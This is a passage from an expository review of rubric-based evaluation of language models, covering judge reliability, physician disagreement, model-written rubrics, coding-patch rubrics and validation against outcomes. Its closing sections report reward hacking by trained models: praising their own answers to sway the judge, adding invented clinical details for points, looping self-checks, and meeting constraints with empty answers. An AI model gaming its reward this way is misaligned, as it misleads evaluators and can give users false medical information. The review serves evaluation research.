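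Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied this problem with ratings of toxic comments. They compared the usual method, in which each person must choose one rating and the ratings are combined into a single label, with methods that account for raters who find more than one rating reasonable. Of five commercial models, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by their alternative.

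Model judges rarely flag doubtful cases. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians could decline to grade an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician declined to grade 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges declined at most 0.5% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, never declined.

### Reducing disagreement and reporting it

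The HealthBench results suggest that graders might disagree less if they had fuller descriptions of the case. If prompts with missing context caused no more disagreement than the others, the split rate in that part of the data would fall from about 19% to 13%. This estimate is optimistic because the study only compared existing prompts. Testing it would require filling in the missing details and having physicians grade new answers.

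Filling in the missing details would also spoil prompts that test whether a model asks for them. For those prompts, the evaluator could tell the graders, but not the model, what is missing and whether a good answer should ask about it. Physicians would then have the same standard in mind, though nobody seems to have tested this on HealthBench.

Adding physicians makes the reference labels more stable because it reduces the effect of random lapses. If a single HealthBench physician has a reliability of 0.37, the average of three would have about 0.64 and the average of five about 0.75. Where two physicians graded each answer in Philipp and colleagues' data, a further physician resolved 91.6% of the answers that had no majority. But a third vote on a yes/no question almost always produces a majority, whether or not the majority is right. If physicians really disagree about what a patient needs,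 extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how they are divided.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by having three senior physicians grade each criterion. The researchers test each physician against the other two, and a fourth decides when those two disagree. A model judge passes if the confidence interval of its macro F1 includes the physicians' average. This rule is less convincing because a smaller test widens the interval and so makes passing easier.

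Evaluators can also report physicians' disagreement instead of reducing it to one label. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest separating the cases on which physicians agree from those on which they split. A judge has probably made a mistake if it contradicts two physicians who agree, but not necessarily if it contradicts one side of a split. Pakull and colleagues also recommend reporting results by level of expert agreement. On rating scales, they found that the spread of judges' ratings differed most from the spread of experts' ratings when the experts were unanimous. However, their measure is strictest on unanimous items, and the judges' average error was slightly smaller on those items.

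The same approach could apply to a model's score. If an answer earns 12 of 20 points on criteria that physicians agree about, and another 4 points depend on verdicts that split them, its score could be reported as a range from 0.6 to 0.8. If two models' ranges overlap, their ranking might depend on which physicians graded them. HealthBench has only two physician verdicts on most cases, so its data can show where two physicians disagree but not whether a larger group would split evenly or nine to one.

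## Rubrics written or revised by models

HealthBench's rubrics took 262 physicians to write, and each PaperBench rubric took weeks. That much work is feasible for a benchmark, which needs a few thousand rubrics at most. Developers who train models on rubric scores need many more, because every new prompt requires its own. He and colleagues had annotators write the AdvancedIF rubrics by hand, but considered this impractical for their training prompts, so they trained a model to write those rubrics.

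### What the model works from

The simplest method gives the model only the prompt. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) told the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to act as a physician, showed it a health conversation and asked it for positive and negative criteria with points.

Model-written rubrics can make a judge less accurate than it is without a rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone. With rubrics written from the prompt and eight sample answers, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

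Sample answers show the model how answers to the question differ, so it can avoid criteria that every answer meets. But in three other comparisons by Shen and colleagues, with a different judge or different pairs, the judge did 1 to 2.4 points worse with rubrics based on sample answers than with no rubric. The researchers' own method did better than no rubric in all four comparisons. If more than two of the eight sample answers meet a criterion, the method splits it into narrower ones. It then discards duplicates and criteria that favor a weaker model's answers.

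*OpenRubrics* (2025) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A model writes criteria that explain the difference, and a filter removes rubrics that don't reproduce the preference.

A model can also write a rubric by imitating expert ones. RubricRAG finds the 20 HealthBench conversations most similar to the new one and shows the model their physician-written rubrics. This requires existing expert rubrics in the same field. Other rubric generators work from reference material, such as the guideline behind GAPS or a task's code repository.

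Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, trained a model on its own rubrics. It first learned the format from about 207,000 existing rubrics, mostly from a public collection that models had generated. Then, for each new question, it wrote eight rubrics. A second model wrote one answer to fit each rubric and graded all eight answers with all eight rubrics. The main part of a rubric's reward was the average, over all eight rubrics, of

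(points that its answer earned on the rubric) / (positive points in the rubric).

A rubric that covers only tone would earn little, because it would lead to an answer that fails the other rubrics' medical criteria. The method's weakness is that a rubric also earns almost nothing for including an important point that the other seven leave out.

### Rubricon step by step

Rubricon, the generator built by Tkachenko and colleagues, needs no training. It starts with five answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. For the question about the feverish child in the first section, it would go through these steps:

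1. GPT-5.1 reads the question and the strong model's answers and drafts five rubrics. Each criterion counts for 5, 3 or 1 points, depending on its importance.
2. A judge grades the eight sample answers on every criterion. Each criterion's "edge" is the strong model's pass rate minus the weak model's. If all five strong answers and one of the three weak ones advise against aspirin, that criterion has an edge of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge.
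3. GPT-5.1 adds useful criteria from the four rejected drafts. It also breaks the question into its separate requirements and adds any that the rubric lacks.
4. The model writes bad answers that the rubric might let through, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists their faults. The model then writes an answer meant to meet every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is missing. That answer might say nothing about giving the child enough to drink, in which case the reviewer's objection becomes a new criterion.
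5. Rubricon removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a weak or evasive answer could meet. If the weak model always gives an exact dose and the strong one usually asks for the child's weight first, a criterion that rewards an exact dose would go.

Rubricon then repeats steps 3 to 5 once. The edge depends on the strong model's answers being better, as they usually are with these two models. But a criterion can also have a high edge because it rewards a habit of GPT-5.1, such as writing long answers.

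### Similar criteria and similar scores

One way to test a generated rubric is to compare its criteria with an expert's. He et al. did this for their AdvancedIF rubric generator, a version of Llama 4 Maverick trained on thousands of expert rubrics. They used a model to match generated criteria to expert ones by meaning, then measured precision (the share of generated criteria that experts had also written) and recall (the share of expert criteria that the generator also produced). Training raised the F1 score, which combines the two, from 0.639 to 0.790.

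The other test is to grade the same answers with both rubrics and compare the scores, usually by rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both rubrics put the answers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. This test is closer to what evaluators need, because a generated rubric could match most of an expert's list and still omit the criterion with the most points, or use very different criteria and still give the same answers the highest scores.

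Dhole ran both tests on 300 HealthBench conversations, using the answers that physicians had written. Word overlap and similarity of meaning compare the criteria, while the last two columns concern the scores:

| How Qwen3-14B wrote the rubric | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Rank correlation of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
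| With random expert rubrics as examples | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| After training to imitate expert rubrics | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| With similar expert rubrics (RubricRAG) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Physicians' own rubrics | – | – | 1 | 0.37 |

RubricRAG did best on both tests, but similar criteria can produce different scores. The reinforcement learning partly rewarded similarity to the physicians' criteria, and the resulting rubrics were at least as similar to those criteria as rubrics written with random examples were. But the scores from the reinforcement learning rubrics agreed least with the physicians'.

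The average in the first row is probably negative because the model worded negative criteria as virtues, so good answers lost points. Some of what looks like poor clinical judgment may therefore be a mistake with plus and minus signs. For a conversation with a woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit, the model, working from the prompt alone, wrote five positive criteria worth 17 points in total and five negative ones worth −17. The negative criteria described good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency of complications (−4 points), so a judge that applies them literally gives a flawless answer 17 − 17 = 0 points. When the model had similar expert rubrics to copy from, it made this mistake in only one of 12 criteria.

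RubricRAG's rubrics were also more repetitive, for example rewarding advice to transfer the woman and penalizing its absence. Physicians write such pairs too, as in the hemophilia rubric, so the repetition isn't always a fault.

### Agreement about which answer is better

Dhole's correlation compares scores across different conversations. To rank models, a rubric has to put several answers to the same question in the right order. Chen and colleagues tested this on 700 questions with expert rubrics, using answers from eight models to each question. The table gives the average rank correlation with the expert rubrics' order:

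| Questions | GenRubric-14B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (300) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Finance (150) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Law (150) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Research reports (100) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Before training, rubrics from GenRubric-14B, a small model, had an agreement of only 0.16 with the expert rubric. Training on existing rubrics raised this to 0.38, and training on the model's own output raised it to 0.46. When Chen and colleagues kept only the three answers that the expert rubric ranked highest, agreement fell to 0.18. Generated rubrics are therefore much better at separating good answers from poor ones than at ordering the best, although three answers of similar quality are hard to order with any rubric.

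Tkachenko and colleagues ran a similar test with newer answers on four benchmarks. Rubricon had an average rank correlation of 0.428 with the expert rubrics, compared with 0.393 for the next-best method, by Shen and colleagues. An agent that could choose its own procedure averaged 0.318.

In the first round of refinement, Rubricon rose from 0.359 for a typical draft to 0.408. The largest gain, 0.026, came from writing bad answers and listing their faults. Choosing the best of five drafts added only 0.005. The second round added 0.020.

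Rubricon's result on HealthBench was 0.388, even though it was given a physician's answer to each question. Medicine was also GenRubric's weakest field. Physicians' criteria may be harder to guess, but short rubrics also produce noisier rankings, and Rubricon did about as badly (0.385) on a set of consumer questions whose expert rubrics average only seven criteria. Evaluators would need a second expert's rubric for the same questions to interpret any of these figures, since two physicians working separately might not agree closely either.

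### What models write well and what they miss

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much a judge gains from a human rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference and favored pairs likely to mislead a judge, for instance because the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. People who had not seen the answers wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each question. The table shows how often judges picked the better answer:

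| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Generating more didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however much it generated, but reached 75% with only two human criteria. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that expose weak criteria.

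The size of the gap depends on the type of task. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Type of task | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 |
| General chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 |

Models write the best rubrics when the request states the criteria. This may explain why the AdvancedIF generator reached an F1 of 0.639 before any training, while five generation methods reached only 0.25 to 0.38 on RubricBench. However, the two studies used different models and matching rules.

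Model-written rubrics are weakest on requests that should not be carried out as written. On the safety questions, human rubrics specify when the assistant should refuse, and the models' rubrics often don't. In another case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumed 3% and fails one that asked for the rate. When a user wants code that converts every possible database query to another format, the human rubric requires the answer to admit that this is unrealistic, while the model's rubric requires full coverage and a particular library that the user never mentioned.

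Models also miss what a request implies about the person asking. For the woman in labor, the prompt-only rubric covers urgent transfer and warning signs. The physicians' rubric also covers what she could do while waiting, and deducts points for maneuvers she could not perform on herself.

Models also add unnecessary criteria. Zhang and colleagues rated 18% of model-written criteria as unnecessary to the request, compared with 10% of human-written ones, and 13% as extremely rigid, compared with 8%. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The researchers call these hallucinations, but a criterion can be sensible even if the human rubric doesn't include it. The human criteria are open to dispute too. The savings rubric also forbids a calculation based on a guessed rate, although many users would welcome one clearly labeled as an example.

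In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) nearly matched the accuracy of human rubrics without using them. They had a model compare preferred and rejected answers in about 36,600 examples and collect criteria that distinguished them. The system learned a weight for each criterion and which prompts it suited, then applied six criteria to each new question. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 59.0% with the judge's own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with human rubrics. On safety, accuracy was 83.8% with the learned criteria and 92.5% with human rubrics.

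This result suggests that the judge could already apply good criteria and mainly lacked the right ones. But the method needs many preference labels, and Sun and colleagues took theirs from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of RubricBench. They removed overlapping text, but the system may still have learned the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators.

### Revising criteria without human labels

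Models can also revise existing rubrics. If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and a model could try to clarify it without new human verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had Claude Opus 5.5 read the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, then rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, Claude rewrote an equal number of other criteria.

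They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two graders. On news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and the control edits produced almost none of this gain. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

On HealthBench, the judges' agreement with one another did not improve, and their macro F1 against physicians fell from 0.681 to 0.659, a drop that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The edits affected only 15% of the HealthBench cases, so this was a weak test. On a third data set, of chatbot conversations, the edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

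An unclear criterion has several possible readings, and the judges' verdicts don't show which one the experts meant, so a rewrite can lead all the judges to agree on the wrong one. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear criteria, then consulting a few human labels or the original instructions. ComplexConstraints did much the same when a judge misunderstood alliteration.

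### How a shared rubric produces agreement

Agreement among judges can also look stronger than it is. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) collected 105,600 gradings of writing tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each graded answers by 32 models to 100 prompts at 11 settings for randomness. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. The intraclass correlation, which differences in strictness also lower, was 0.67.

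Averaging over 100 prompts explains part of the difference. The models were also easy to rank, because they ranged from ones that often wrote incoherent text to strong reasoning models. The same judges could be good enough for a leaderboard and still score individual answers unreliably. Those individual scores matter more when developers use them to train a model.

Song and colleagues then varied how much of the rubric the judges shared, using answers from two of the models. The average correlation between judges was about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric, and about 0.62 when they shared five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own criteria under them. The researchers conclude that shared structure accounts for about 62% of the agreement and call much of the consensus an illusion.

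That seems too harsh. Judges with different rubrics grade different things, as Diederich's essay readers did without shared criteria. Rubrics are partly meant to produce agreement. The study had no human grades, so it can't establish which rubrics were more accurate.

In one task, two of the judges gave similar scores but missed a serious flaw. A model's investor presentation for a Chinese education company projected rapid growth in after-school tutoring, although China had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. The two judges scored it 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 and praised its professional style. When Song and colleagues had each judge recall relevant facts before writing a rubric, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

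Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, and expect reviewing to take far less time than writing rubrics from scratch. The reviewers would need to look for missing criteria as well as bad ones, because someone who checked only the criteria listed for the tutoring company might find nothing wrong with them.

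## Whether rubric scores match evidence from outside the rubric

Evaluators need evidence that doesn't come from the rubric or its authors to find what the rubric omits, such as the law that ruled out the tutoring company's plan. Researchers can compare scores with test results for code, and with guidelines and patient outcomes for medicine. Developers who train models on rubric scores can also check whether the answers improve along with the scores.

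### Agentic rubrics

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent write coding rubrics after exploring the project. The agent reads the issue and searches the code for the parts involved, but it never sees the accepted solution or the tests that decide whether a patch passes. It then writes weighted criteria under four headings:

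- File change: the edits are small, in sensible places and sufficient for the fix.
- Spec alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things on a large scale or change dependencies needlessly.
- Runtime: the code should behave as intended, as far as a reader can tell.

A judge then grades each patch by reading it, so nobody has to set up an environment to run the project's code.

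The researchers used these rubrics to choose the best of 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics and GPT-5 judged the patches. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the chosen patch passed the tests, for patches by two open-weight models:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| With tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
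| By a judge without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| By a judge with an agentic rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubrics recovered about 60% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. The judge achieved most of that by reading the patch without a rubric, and the rubric added only about four points.

### Rubric scores and test results

Choosing one patch from 16 requires only a rough ranking. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek and colleagues at the software company Faros AI tested whether rubric scores could measure patch quality more generally, which would let a company compare coding agents on its own projects even where tests are missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a median of 10 criteria, and GPT-5.4 graded 7,291 patches from 15 systems. Writing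 a rubric typically cost about 25 cents, and grading a patch about half a cent.

They compared the scores with the tests using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Within one task, this is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher on the rubric than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. If two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failing ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the passing patch scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and scoring every passing patch above every failing one gives 1.

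On the 400 tasks with patches of both kinds, the mean AUROC was 0.826, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.805 to 0.847. The rubrics ordered the patches perfectly on 27% of these tasks and did no better than guessing on 9%. Gerek and colleagues had used some of the tasks to tune the instructions for writing rubrics, but the mean was just as high (0.838) on the others.

Raghavendra and colleagues report a higher AUROC, 0.886, but they seem to have pooled the patches from all tasks. A pooled figure can be high simply because patches for easy tasks pass more often and score higher.

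Scores this accurate are useful for comparing groups of patches, but relying on them to accept individual patches is risky. Patches that passed the tests scored 0.836 on average, and those that failed scored 0.513. But 645 of the failing patches, or 18%, scored at least 0.836. The published figures imply that between 16% and 26% of all patches scoring that high had failed.

The scores also depend on which rubric the agent writes. When GPT-5.4 graded patches five times with the same rubric, its judgments changed on only 4.8% of criteria. When Sonnet wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score moved by 0.11 on average. The mean AUROC barely changed, so the new rubrics were about as good as the old ones. But a difference of 0.1 between two patches may not hold under a new rubric.

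Gerek and colleagues also ranked the 15 systems by their average score on failed patches, because an average over all patches would mostly repeat the pass rate. The rank correlation between this order and the order by pass rate was 0.968. It was still 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system had failed.

Better systems therefore seem to come closer to a solution when they fail. Of the weakest system's failed attempts, 3.8% passed at least some of the tests for the requested change, compared with 29.8% of the strongest system's.

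The pass rates ranged from 25% to 79%, so the systems were fairly easy to rank. Agents of similar strength would be a harder test. The strongest system's failing patches scored only 0.06 lower than its passing ones, compared with 0.48 for the weakest system. The judge probably misses some of the subtler faults in a strong system's patches. Some of the failing patches are also probably correct, since OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks and the strongest system failed only about 100.

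### Why scores and tests disagree

Gerek and colleagues examined individual disagreements between rubric scores and tests and found errors in both. One issue was about a crash in Django, a web framework, when a user entered a year outside the allowed range. Thirteen of the 15 systems extended the existing code for handling invalid dates, and the nine that changed only the affected file got a perfect rubric score. All 15 failed the test because it required the exact text "0-0-0", which was not in the issue.

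A bad patch can also pass the tests. Another Django issue asked that the default sort fields no longer affect how the database groups results. One patch also removed this effect for sort fields that a programmer had explicitly requested. It passed every test but scored 0.083 on the rubric. The patch failed one criterion because of the unwanted change, but most of the points it lost were for other criteria. Some of these required the original author's method, and the judge wrongly marked others as unmet.

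Other disagreements were clearly the judge's errors. A patch to the astronomy library Astropy contained a malformed line that stopped the program from loading, yet it scored 0.943. A syntax checker would have caught the mistake without running the code. In a third Django task, four systems submitted the same change to a default file permission. Three scored 0.76 and the other scored 0.24.

The criteria can be too narrow. The human-written solutions accepted by the projects scored only 0.814 on average, and 9% of them scored below 0.5. Some of these solutions may have real shortcomings, but they lost the most points under file change, where a criterion can easily prescribe one location for the fix. The rubrics were also better at separating passing patches from failing ones when the passing patches resembled the accepted solution (an AUROC of 0.872) than when they didn't (0.763). Narrow criteria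 could explain this difference, but so could memorization, since Sonnet was trained after all the tasks and their solutions were public.

The case studies don't establish how common each cause is. Raghavendra and colleagues estimated this for 100 tasks by having GPT-5 classify the criteria that patches failed. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 considered 54% of the failed criteria useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It dismissed the other 46% as too specific, redundant or otherwise unhelpful, even though it had made the original verdicts itself and so was not a very independent reviewer. The similar gap between tests and criteria in SWE Atlas is more convincing because engineers wrote those criteria and other experts reviewed them.

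All of this evidence comes from Python projects and mostly from small changes (the median accepted solution is seven lines long), so it may not apply to larger features.

### Medical criteria and guidelines

In medicine, a guideline can serve as a partial check on criteria that physicians wrote from their own knowledge. Kaul and Khurshid compared all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines and similar documents:

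| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The document has nothing on the subject | 67 |
| The document contradicts the criterion | 28 |
| The document notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| The criterion isn't clinical | 150 |

Gemini 3 Flash sorted the criteria and searched for supporting passages, and Kaul and Khurshid checked the results by hand. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 89% had support, an estimate they lowered to 86% to allow for errors.

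This result is reassuring about the accuracy of the criteria. The 28 contradicted criteria affect at most 28 of the 525 conversations, or about 5%, and in some of these cases the physicians may have been right and the document out of date. But the check can't detect missing criteria or show that a criterion deserves its points.

Kaul and Khurshid see the high figure as a problem because they suspect that the physicians deferred to documents. They contrast it with large studies in which doctors' treatment followed guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, and cite another in which doctors seemed to follow guidelines less when treating their own relatives. But the two percentages measure different things. The figure for practice falls when a doctor forgets a recommended test, which a physician with time to write a rubric would probably include. The study of relatives is better evidence for their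 view, because it suggests that some departures from guidelines are deliberate.

### The case for treatment outcomes

Guidelines and physicians' judgments are both indirect evidence about whether a treatment works. Kaul and Khurshid argue that rubric scores still need to be checked against what happened to real patients after treatment.

The first part of their argument is that agreement among graders can't replace a known correct answer. They took 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed on 66% of the cases. If those unanimous verdicts were correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could range from 66%, if it was wrong on every other case, to 100%, if it was right on all of them. The physicians' accuracy would then be about 88% or 78.5%, respectively. Neither extreme is plausible, and even the unanimous verdicts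 could be wrong, but the verdicts alone can't determine where between the extremes the true accuracy lies.

The second part of the argument treats a rubric score as an intermediate measure, like the level of a substance in the blood. Researchers used to judge many treatments by such measures, and sometimes found later that improving the measure did little for patients. Screening has had similar disappointments. Software that finds as many polyps as possible during a colonoscopy isn't necessarily best for the patient, because some polyps grow too slowly ever to cause harm and treating them carries risks.

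Kaul and Khurshid also examined how evaluators choose their standard of correctness. They started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Of these, 789 nominally involved treatment, and 89% of those relied on guidelines or human opinion. Only 180 of the 789 were reusable benchmarks that really focused on treatment, and 16 of these used patients' outcomes. All 16 took the outcomes from patient records rather than randomized trials. A model made the first classification from titles and abstracts, so the numbers may be slightly off.

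The best reply is that outcomes are a poor standard for grading a single answer. A patient can recover after bad advice or die after good advice. Randomized trials average out such luck, but they measure average effects in patients who met the entry rules, which often exclude people such as an 87-year-old with five prescriptions. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge these limits, but answer that researchers can correct for some flaws in a trial's design and use data on individual participants to study smaller groups.

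Guidelines also draw on trials, so the 881 supported criteria have some connection to outcomes. Criteria about things like tone have no such connection, and Kaul and Khurshid leave those to people.

Outcomes are therefore better for checking a whole benchmark than for grading each answer. Kaul and Khurshid propose asking models to predict the results of completed trials, which avoids testing AI advice on patients. Evaluators could then check whether models with higher rubric scores also make better predictions. If they don't, the criteria about treatment would be suspect.

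Even that would test only whether a model's answers about treatments are correct. A correct answer helps patients only if they understand it and act on it. The direct test would be to give similar people answers from models with different rubric scores, then compare whether they sought the right care and how their health turned out.

### Training a model on rubric scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns to produce more like the ones that earned a high reward. When the reward is a rubric score, training reinforces anything that raises the score, including things the rubric's writers never intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward in ways that defeat the purpose of the task.

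The false counts in the dragon invitation were one example. He and colleagues also saw the model add remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" In its answer to the kindergarten teacher, the model followed most jokes with a note on which instructions they met, wrote a revised set, then repeated the whole answer.

In the published example, the two added criteria against self-praise and unfinished answers removed this behavior, and the model simply wrote five jokes. He et al. show the effect only through examples and don't report how often the behavior occurred before and after.

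The changes stopped the model from arguing with the judge, but they didn't ensure that it followed every instruction. The teacher wanted about half of the jokes to involve fruit or vegetables, but all five did. The model trained with the better judge wrote a dragon invitation with ten exclamation points, although the user's limit was five.

Training did raise scores overall. The table shows the AdvancedIF average under three rules for turning verdicts into a reward:

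| Reward | AdvancedIF average |
|---|---|
| No rubric training | 51.4 |
| Share of criteria met | 53.6 |
| Half share of criteria, half all-or-nothing | 55.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 58.1 |

He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward pushes the model to satisfy the whole list, and that partial credit may add more noise from the judge's mistakes. The strict reward also trained the model on exactly what the benchmark measured, so the order might be different if the benchmark gave partial credit.

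The gains were smaller on benchmarks by other researchers. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward rose from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge and from 89.9% to 90.0% on IFEval, where there was little room for improvement. The MultiChallenge gain is about eight of 273 conversations and could be due to chance. The same judge, o3-mini, graded AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, so a style that it scores highly could have raised both scores.

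### Medical details that no criterion checks

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI company Baichuan on its medical model, describes a problem with the previous version, which learned mainly from rubric rewards. Once that model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the last few points, which made false statements more likely.

A rubric like HealthBench's encourages this, because a false detail usually loses no points unless a negative criterion covers it. In the fever example from the first section, an answer could list six warning signs and an invented seventh and still earn full marks for the list. KMed-31B, which gives long answers, may have learned to do something similar.

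Baichuan added a second reward that doesn't depend on the rubric. One model splits each answer into separate factual claims. An agent then searches guidelines and other medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. This can catch an invented warning sign even if no rubric criterion mentions it.

The fact checker has weaknesses too. Searching for every claim would be too slow, so the system reuses earlier results for claims that look equivalent. Baichuan acknowledges that the system can confuse two claims that differ only slightly in dose, which can matter medically, and had to add a further correction for such errors.

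Baichuan's new model scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, ahead of GPT-5.2, and the company also reports fewer false statements. Baichuan ran these tests itself and trained the model to satisfy rubrics and a fact checker, so the results provide little evidence about how patients would fare.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Mathematics provides a cleaner test because every problem has a known answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained with rubrics that reward good reasoning. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, one model got stuck rewriting and rechecking earlier steps in 48.1% of its attempts. The rubric gave credit for visible checking, so the model kept checking and often ran out of space before giving an answer.

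This happened partly because each solution received one overall reward, which encourages or discourages all of its steps together, whether they are right or wrong. In a sample of 1,000 solutions by an untrained model, 18% of the steps in solutions with a correct answer were wrong, and half of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were right.

Xie and colleagues instead had the judge link each criterion to a particular step and rewarded only that step, based on how it compared with the same step in other attempts. They calculated the reward for a correct final answer separately, so a high rubric score couldn't distort it. Looping fell to 26.5% of AIME attempts, and the share of attempts with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with ordinary rubric rewards, by 3.6 percentage points for a small model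 and 2.8 for a larger one. The method also did best on three of four code-generation benchmarks.

Reward hacking also happens without rubrics, even when a program checks the answers. Yoon and colleagues trained five versions of small models with a reward for satisfying constraints that a program can check. On average, the models satisfied 44.9% of IFBench's prompts after training, up from 27.0%, but the quality of their answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The models had learned to satisfy the constraints with answers that said very little.

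In this case, rubrics served as the outside evidence. Yoon and colleagues used AdvancedIF and two other rubric-based benchmarks to compare the models before and after training. Only 14 of 45 comparisons showed an improvement. One model passed 18% of AdvancedIF's single-message prompts before training and 12% afterwards. The rubrics include criteria about content, so they detected damage that the constraint score did not.

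Yoon and colleagues then looked for a reward that would preserve an answer's content. They measured how likely the original model was to write the same answer when given only the request, without the constraints. A sensible reply to the request should be fairly likely, unlike a string of five numbers.

Simply rewarding higher likelihood led one model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Its answers more than tripled in length, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9. The version that worked gives a small bonus only when the likelihood is within a range. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its answer without the constraints.

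With this reward, the five models satisfied 34.6% of IFBench's prompts, a smaller gain than before, but their quality rating stayed at 4.6. They improved in 40 of the 45 comparisons on the rubric benchmarks. But model judges produced both the quality ratings and the rubric verdicts, so a preference that such judges share could have raised both.
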